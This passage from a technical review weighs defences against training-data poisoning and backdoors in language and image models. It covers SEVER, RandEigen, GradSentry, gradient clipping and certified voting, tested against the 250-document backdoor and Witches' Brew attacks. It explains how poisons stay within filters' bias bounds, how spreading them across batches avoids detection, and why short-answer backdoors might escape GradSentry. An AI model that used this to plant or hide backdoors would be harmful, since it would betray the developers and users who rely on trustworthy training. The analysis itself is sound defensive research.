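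The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

| Model | Training text | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | √ε |
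|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 0.0059 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 0.0013 |

With a constant of 1, a filter would guarantee a bias of at most 0.0013σ for the largest model. At the illustrative noise scale of 1,000 sequences used earlier for language models, σ is at most about 32 times the length of the average gradient, so the bias is at most 4% of that length for the largest model and 19% for the smallest. These bounds would rule out an attack that cancels or reverses the clean gradient, but not the backdoor.

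The filter probably wouldn't have found the documents either. If it examined gradients from the largest model's whole corpus with a threshold of 4.47σ², it would detect 250 poisons only if they averaged about 1,500σ from the clean mean. A single poison in a batch of 1,000 sequences would need to be about 59σ away, even before allowing for sampling noise. Souly and colleagues didn't test a gradient filter, so their poisons' distance from the clean mean is unknown.

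Accumulation may explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. In one pass over the data, each poisoned document contributes one gradient, divided by the batch size. If clean text hardly affects the model's response to the trigger, the total push depends on the number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. By contrast, the total drift that the filter's bound permits becomes 4.7 times larger when the corpus goes from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens at the same batch size. The bound per step is 4.7 times smaller, but training takes 22 times as many steps.

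Manoj and Blum had already proved a similar result for simpler models. In their setting, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the complexity of the model class, and the attack still works when there is so much clean data that the poisoned share is vanishingly small.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. In both cases, the number of poisons again largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Packing many poisons into one batch made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. An attacker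 therefore has little reason to form the large clusters that a batch filter detects best.

This evidence has limits. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so the clean loss can't be completely flat in the relevant directions. The pretraining attacks produced simple behaviours, and more complex ones might require more poison. The experiments also didn't test whether these behaviours would survive the safety training that developers normally apply after pretraining.

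### Which attack goals the guarantee covers

The clean loss is an average that weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. If an attack raises the loss by 3 on a fraction q of clean inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the clean loss rises by 3q.

| Attack | Share of clean inputs affected | Rise in average clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 100% | 3 |
| Aimed at a group that makes up 1% of the data | 1% | 0.03 |
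| Aimed at one input in a million | 0.0001% | 0.000003 |
| Backdoor with a trigger absent from clean data | 0% | 0 |

In the best case, with a strongly convex loss, σ = ξ = 1, 1% poison and a constant of 1, SEVER limits the extra loss to 0.01. That limit rules out the first two attacks but not the others. For a deep network, the theorem doesn't limit the loss. It guarantees only that the clean gradient ends up small, so it rules out even indiscriminate damage only in that narrow sense.

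Strong convexity can restrict a backdoor indirectly by keeping the parameters close to those that fit clean data best. This helps less when the attacker needs to change the parameters only slightly, which may be the case if the trigger is large.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, which introduces RandEigen, acknowledges that attacks might exist that bias each training step only slightly and still achieve a malicious goal, and leaves them to future work. It also mentions an existing backdoor attack whose poisons have internal representations statistically indistinguishable from those of clean examples, and says that a defence like RandEigen would fail if an attacker could do the same with gradients. Its threat model excludes attacks that stay within the bias bound, which very probably include the 250-document backdoors.

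## Measured defence results set against the theory

The 250-document backdoors probably work within a filter's limit on gradient bias, while RandEigen blocked nearly every attack in its tests despite a proven limit of 116σ or more. Neither result contradicts the theory, because the proofs limit the gradient bias while the tests mostly report accuracy or attack success. Three gaps lie between a proof and a test result:

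- slack in the proof, which is the difference between the proven limit on the gradient bias and the bias that attacks cause in practice;
- harm per unit of bias, since the same bias may ruin one model and leave another unaffected;
- the adaptation gap, which is the difference between results under fixed attacks, designed without regard to the defence, and results under attacks designed to get past it.

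Measuring the slack requires comparing the filtered average gradient with the clean one at the same parameters, which few studies do. The HiDRA experiments did, and the measured bias matched the predicted value, so chunked filtering has little slack. Anderson and Phillips measured the error of robust averages on synthetic data without a model, so they could not measure harm. Hong and colleagues came closest to measuring harm per unit of bias, because they recorded the length and direction of poisoned gradients as well as the loss of accuracy. The best evidence on the adaptation gap comes from HiDRA and from Koh and colleagues, whose adapted attacks defeated detectors that had stopped every earlier attack they tried. Tests of SEVER, RandEigen and GradSentry mostly report the end result.

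### What a test can show about a worst-case bound

A worst-case bound covers every attack that its assumptions allow. Suppose a proof limits the bias to B. The largest bias that any tested attack causes is a lower limit on the true worst case, while B is an upper limit. Testing more attacks can only raise the lower limit, so surviving them all doesn't show whether a defence's worst case is close to B or far below it.

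The number of attacks tested can't be treated like an ordinary sample size, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. If 16 attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks and the defence stopped all 16, its failure rate would be below about 17% with 95% confidence. But a capable attacker looks for an attack that works, even if only one in a million does.

A loose bound leaves it uncertain how much damage an attacker could do. For a filter on whole gradients, there is little uncertainty because an attacker with direct control of the gradients can come close to the proven limit. The gap between known attacks and the proven limit is wide for RandEigen, but a better proof could lower the limit without any change to the code, so the loose bound isn't evidence that the defence fails.

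A test can refute a bound only if it measures the bias and runs the procedure that the proof covers. SEVER's published tests did not include the variance check, so even very poor results would not have contradicted its theorem.

### Witches' Brew and a filter on features

The *Witches' Brew* attack (Geiping, 2020) shows that a targeted attack may need little bias. The attacker picks one test image and a wrong label for it, then takes training images that correctly have that label. An optimiser changes their pixels slightly, by at most 16 out of 255 in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, until the poisons' average gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label. The poisons keep their correct labels, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong.

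The attacker needs only one trained network to craft poisons that work on new networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a ResNet-18 gave the chosen image the attacker's label in 90% of trials. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

Let g be the average gradient over the mixed data, g′ the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower, and γ the angle between them. A training step of size α lowers the attacker's loss if

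αK < cos γ · |g′| / |g|

where K limits how fast g′ can change as the parameters move. (The printed proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but its proof has it the right way up.) Any positive cosine is therefore enough if the steps are small. Geiping found that the cosine turned negative in clean training after an early phase, while in poisoned training it stayed positive.

The poison thus has to outweigh the clean gradient only in the direction of g′. Suppose the clean average gradient is 0.1σ long and its cosine with g′ is −0.1. Its component along g′ is then −0.01σ, so a bias just above 0.01σ reverses the sign. That is about a twentieth of the 0.21σ that a filter with a threshold of 4.47σ² permits at 1% poison. Once the sign is reversed, extra poison may achieve little. In the experiments, the attack's success rate was 90% with 1% poison, 95% with 4% and 90% with 6%.

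Geiping also tested a filter that removes images whose features inside the network, rather than their gradients, are outliers. The table gives average counts for CIFAR-10 with 4% poison.

| Share removed | Poisons caught | Clean images removed | Poisons caught by random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 252 | 200 |
| 20% | 467 | 533 | 400 |

The percentages seem to refer to a single class. Removing 500 images at random would catch 200 poisons only if 40% of the images were poisoned, and 2,000 of the 5,000 images with the attacker's label are poisons. After the filter removed 10%, about 1,752 poisons remained, more than three times the 500 that had been enough for 90% success.

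This failure is weak evidence about SEVER because, although the poisons had ordinary features, the attack deliberately gives them gradients with a common direction. RandEigen later stopped a version of the attack on MNIST. Filtering each class separately would be harder, because 40% of the attacker's class would be poisoned and SEVER's proof covers contamination only up to about 3%.

Adding noise to the gradients weakened the attack, but reducing its success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knows the noise level can add similar noise while crafting the poisons, and Geiping reports that this simple counter-attack works well.

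### Clipping and noise

In the same year, Hong and colleagues tested clipping and noise on several simpler attacks. They report accuracy loss in relative terms, so a fall from 60% to 51% counts as a 15% loss.

Hong and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on a linear classifier for two kinds of clothing, using up to 40 poisons for every 100 clean images. At that rate, random label-flipping reduced an undefended model's accuracy by 2.8%, and clipping limited the drop to 1.1%. A stronger attack lowered accuracy by 17.8%, and clipping more tightly increased the drop to 21.7%. Adding noise didn't help against either attack. The stronger attack used only three distinct points, including a coat image repeated 3,970 times. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic.

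These two attacks show that the size of poisoned gradients doesn't predict harm. Both attacks used the same number of poisons, and without a defence, their poisoned gradients averaged about 2.5 times the length of the clean ones. Yet the stronger attack did more than six times as much damage. Gradient length doesn't measure bias, and the directions may well have differed, but a limit on length alone can't separate a mild attack from a severe one.

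The targeted attacks added poisoned data while an already trained model was being trained further. The last two columns of the table describe the same clipping and noise setting.

| Attack | Model | Success without defence | Success with defence | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poison | Logistic regression, purchase records | 46.6% | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| One poison | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 21% | 15% |
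| Several poisons | Logistic regression, purchase records | 100% | 7.1% | 75% |

Clipping alone hardly reduced the success of attacks with several poisons. It raised the average number of poisons an attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43, a real but small obstacle. Noise stopped these attacks only at a level that also destroyed most of the model's usefulness.

In the CIFAR-10 row, 21% of the targets changed class, which looks odd given the theory. With gradients clipped at length 0.1 and one poison among 50,000 images, the bias is at most 0.000004. At the stated learning rate and batch size, the poison's own gradients could move the parameters by at most about 0.001 in total over 50 passes.

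The success criterion may explain this. The researchers tried up to 100 candidate poisons for each target and counted an attack as successful if any of them led to a misclassification at any point in the retraining. Some targets near a class boundary may have been misclassified because of ordinary training fluctuations, which the added noise would make more common. A control run without poison would show how many successes the attack caused.

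A model's starting parameters can also reduce the harm from poisoning, even when nothing limits the bias during retraining. In one test, Hong and colleagues trained the original model with clipping and noise, then retrained it on poisoned data without either. One poison succeeded against 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% when the original model had ordinary training.

### GradSentry

GradSentry's score doesn't depend on the covariance across examples. Zhao and colleagues take the part of one example's output-layer gradient that they keep, which is itself a matrix, and compute its 16 largest singular values. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is

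−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

A gradient with one dominant direction scores about 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. Eight equal directions give 0.75, which is close to the best threshold on one of the datasets. The filter removes examples that score above a threshold, which is set at the dip between two peaks in the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with a poison rate of 10%. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Attack success fell to zero, from between 50% and 99.5% without a defence. Recall also stayed at 100% at poison rates from 1% to 90%.

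The filter removes some clean data too. At poison rates up to 5%, its average F1 was 82.38%, which with perfect recall means that roughly three in ten flagged examples were clean. On datasets with no poison, it kept more than 99% of the examples in three cases but only 89.4% on WebQA, a set of web search questions. At the same error rate and with 1% poison, it would remove about ten clean WebQA examples for every poisoned one.

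Zhao and colleagues also tested GraCeFul, a 2025 filter that clusters per-example gradients. It missed about 11% of the WebQA poisons, or nearly 40 examples, yet attack success was zero. Unlike in the *Witches' Brew* tests, a partial filter was enough here. Two people worked on both GradSentry and GraCeFul, so this comparison isn't an independent re-test of either method.

All four attacks taught the model to produce the same phrase, a request to click a malicious link. This makes the evidence narrower than 16 combinations suggest, because GradSentry inspects the output layer. That layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token that counts towards the loss, so it can't have more nonzero singular values than there are such tokens. If only the answer counts, as is common in fine-tuning, a one-token answer with an end marker is much shorter than the malicious phrase and gives at most two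 nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed 0.25.

GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting long answers. Under the same assumption, a backdoor that swaps one short answer for another would score no higher than 0.25, far below the usual thresholds. A threshold low enough to catch it would also remove many clean examples. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this kind of backdoor.

In the adaptive attack on GradSentry in Appendix J, the attacker knew the scoring method, the threshold rule and the inspected layer. The attacker added sentences asking for a careful answer and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious phrase, which stayed in place. GradSentry again caught every poison on all four datasets. This isn't surprising if the length and variety of the output drive the score, since the attack doesn't shorten the phrase.

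GradSentry claims in its appendix that any change which keeps a backdoor effective also keeps its gradient detectable, but no theorem supports this. The appendix also describes a stronger attack that would directly minimise the scores while keeping the backdoor effective, but leaves it to future work. GradSentry proves no limit on gradient bias, the number of missed poisons or harm.

### Finding poisons that the network has already fitted

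Poisoned examples that the model has already fitted have almost no gradient left, a problem that a different use of gradients addresses. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) starts from methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a particular prediction. One common method multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the test input and adds up the results over several stages of training. An example that the model predicts confidently has a small gradient, so the method ranks it as unimportant even if it decided the prediction.

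Their remedy is to renormalise the gradients so that short ones count as much as long ones. In one experiment with 10,000 clean and 150 malicious examples, this improved the ranking of the malicious examples by a factor of up to 25. The defence then looks for test inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples and removes those examples. It sometimes found every poison without flagging any clean data, and the paper reports success against an attacker who optimised the poisons to evade it.

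Using normalised gradients only to rank examples, and not to update the model, avoids one drawback of normalising gradients during training. The method has no guarantee, and it can't help when a gradient is exactly zero, as in the support vector machine with two features. The defender must also examine an input that the attacker is targeting, which for a backdoor means an input containing the trigger.

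### Guarantees from voting

Other defences prove guarantees about the final prediction rather than the gradient. According to Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the most popular provable defence against poisoning trains many models on different parts of the data and lets them vote.

In the simplest version, a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k separate parts, based only on the example itself. Each model trains on one part, so an added poison can change only one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on an image and the leading class beats the runner-up by 150 votes to 60. Forty-four poisons could at most turn this into 106 to 104, so they can't change the result. The proof doesn't require bounded gradients, convexity or knowledge of the attack. It also covers inputs with a trigger, because it compares the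 votes on the same input with and without the poison.

The guarantee depends on the number of poisons, not their share of the data. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models tolerates only 124 poisons, or 0.25% of CIFAR-10. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a defender needs to split the training data into at least 501 parts. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, so each part would have about 520 million. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

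Rose and Oprea use random samples of the training data instead of fixed parts, and they add noise to the images and sometimes to the labels. Their attacker can alter a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and can also alter the test input. They measure how much the attack changes the distribution of noisy training samples with an f-divergence, which compares two probability distributions using the ratio of their probabilities. If the attack can make only a small change to this distribution, it can shift the vote shares only slightly.

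Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each sample contains 500 images from that set, about 39% of samples contain at least one poisoned image. If one poisoned image were enough to determine a model's vote, the attacker could move 39 percentage points of the vote from the leading class to another, so the lead would have to exceed 79 points.

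Noise relaxes that requirement. Let u be the largest change to an image divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a sample with s poisons, the total variation is at most 2Φ(u√s / 2) − 1. With u = 1, the bound is 0.38 for one poison and 0.52 for two. Its average over all samples is 0.16, so a lead of 33 points is enough. The framework can combine other divergences to get tighter certificates, and it reproduces the exact certificates of two earlier methods.

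Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted attack can change the answer. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of inputs against a backdoor attack that poisons 2% of the training images, or about 260 of 13,000. That is below the accuracy of guessing between two digits, but guessing provides no proof of resistance to attack. An earlier method that added noise but didn't sample gave no useful certificate above 0.5% poison.

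If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the permitted changes were limited to the equivalent of switching one pixel from black to white. In tests on the full MNIST data without a trigger, doubling this limit removed nearly all the advantage over sampling without noise. Adding noise to labels helped only on two-class problems, where the certificates covered up to 3.5% poison.

The computation also requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Training each model on a small sample lowers its accuracy, and noise lowers it further. Hammoudeh and Lowd noted in 2022 that certified defences could produce up to ten times as many errors on clean data. They also judged that defences without proofs generally performed much better in practice.

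### The defences side by side

The bounds in the table's last column use different units. The filters limit the gradient bias in multiples of σ, clipping limits it as an absolute length, and the voting methods limit changes to predictions. The values for SEVER and chunked filtering assume a threshold of 4.47σ². "Chunked" again means 1,700 chunks, and c is the clipping length.

| Defence | Guarantee | Model | Did the attacker adapt? | Result | Value of the bound |
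|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVER | Bias of order σ√ε | Linear, 5,116 features | Partly | Error up to 13.5% on Enron data, 3% poison | 0.37σ, but the tests omitted the variance check |
| Chunked filtering | Bias of order σ√(εd) | 1.7 million parameters | Yes | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell 62 points, 20% malicious clients | 44σ |
| RandEigen | Bias up to √20(2/ε + 2)σ | 260,000 parameters | Only to an older filter | 93.4% accuracy on MNIST, 20% malicious clients | None at 20%; 116σ at 8.3% |
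| Clipping and noise, tested by Hong and colleagues | Bias up to 2εc | Small convolutional network | No | One-poison success fell from 50% to 21% | 0.000004 for c = 0.1 |
| Gradient noise against *Witches' Brew* | – | ResNet-18 | Yes, in one test | Success below 15% cost over 20 points of accuracy | – |
| GradSentry | None | 7 billion parameters | Yes, but without shortening the output | Caught every poison | – |
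| Renormalised influence | None | – | Yes | Caught up to 100% of poisons | – |
| Voting over k separate parts | Prediction can't change | – | Covers every attack within the limit | – | At most 124 poisons for k = 250 |
| Sampling with noise | Prediction can't change | – | Covers every attack within the limit | Over 45% certified accuracy on digits 1 and 7 | 2% poison with small changes |
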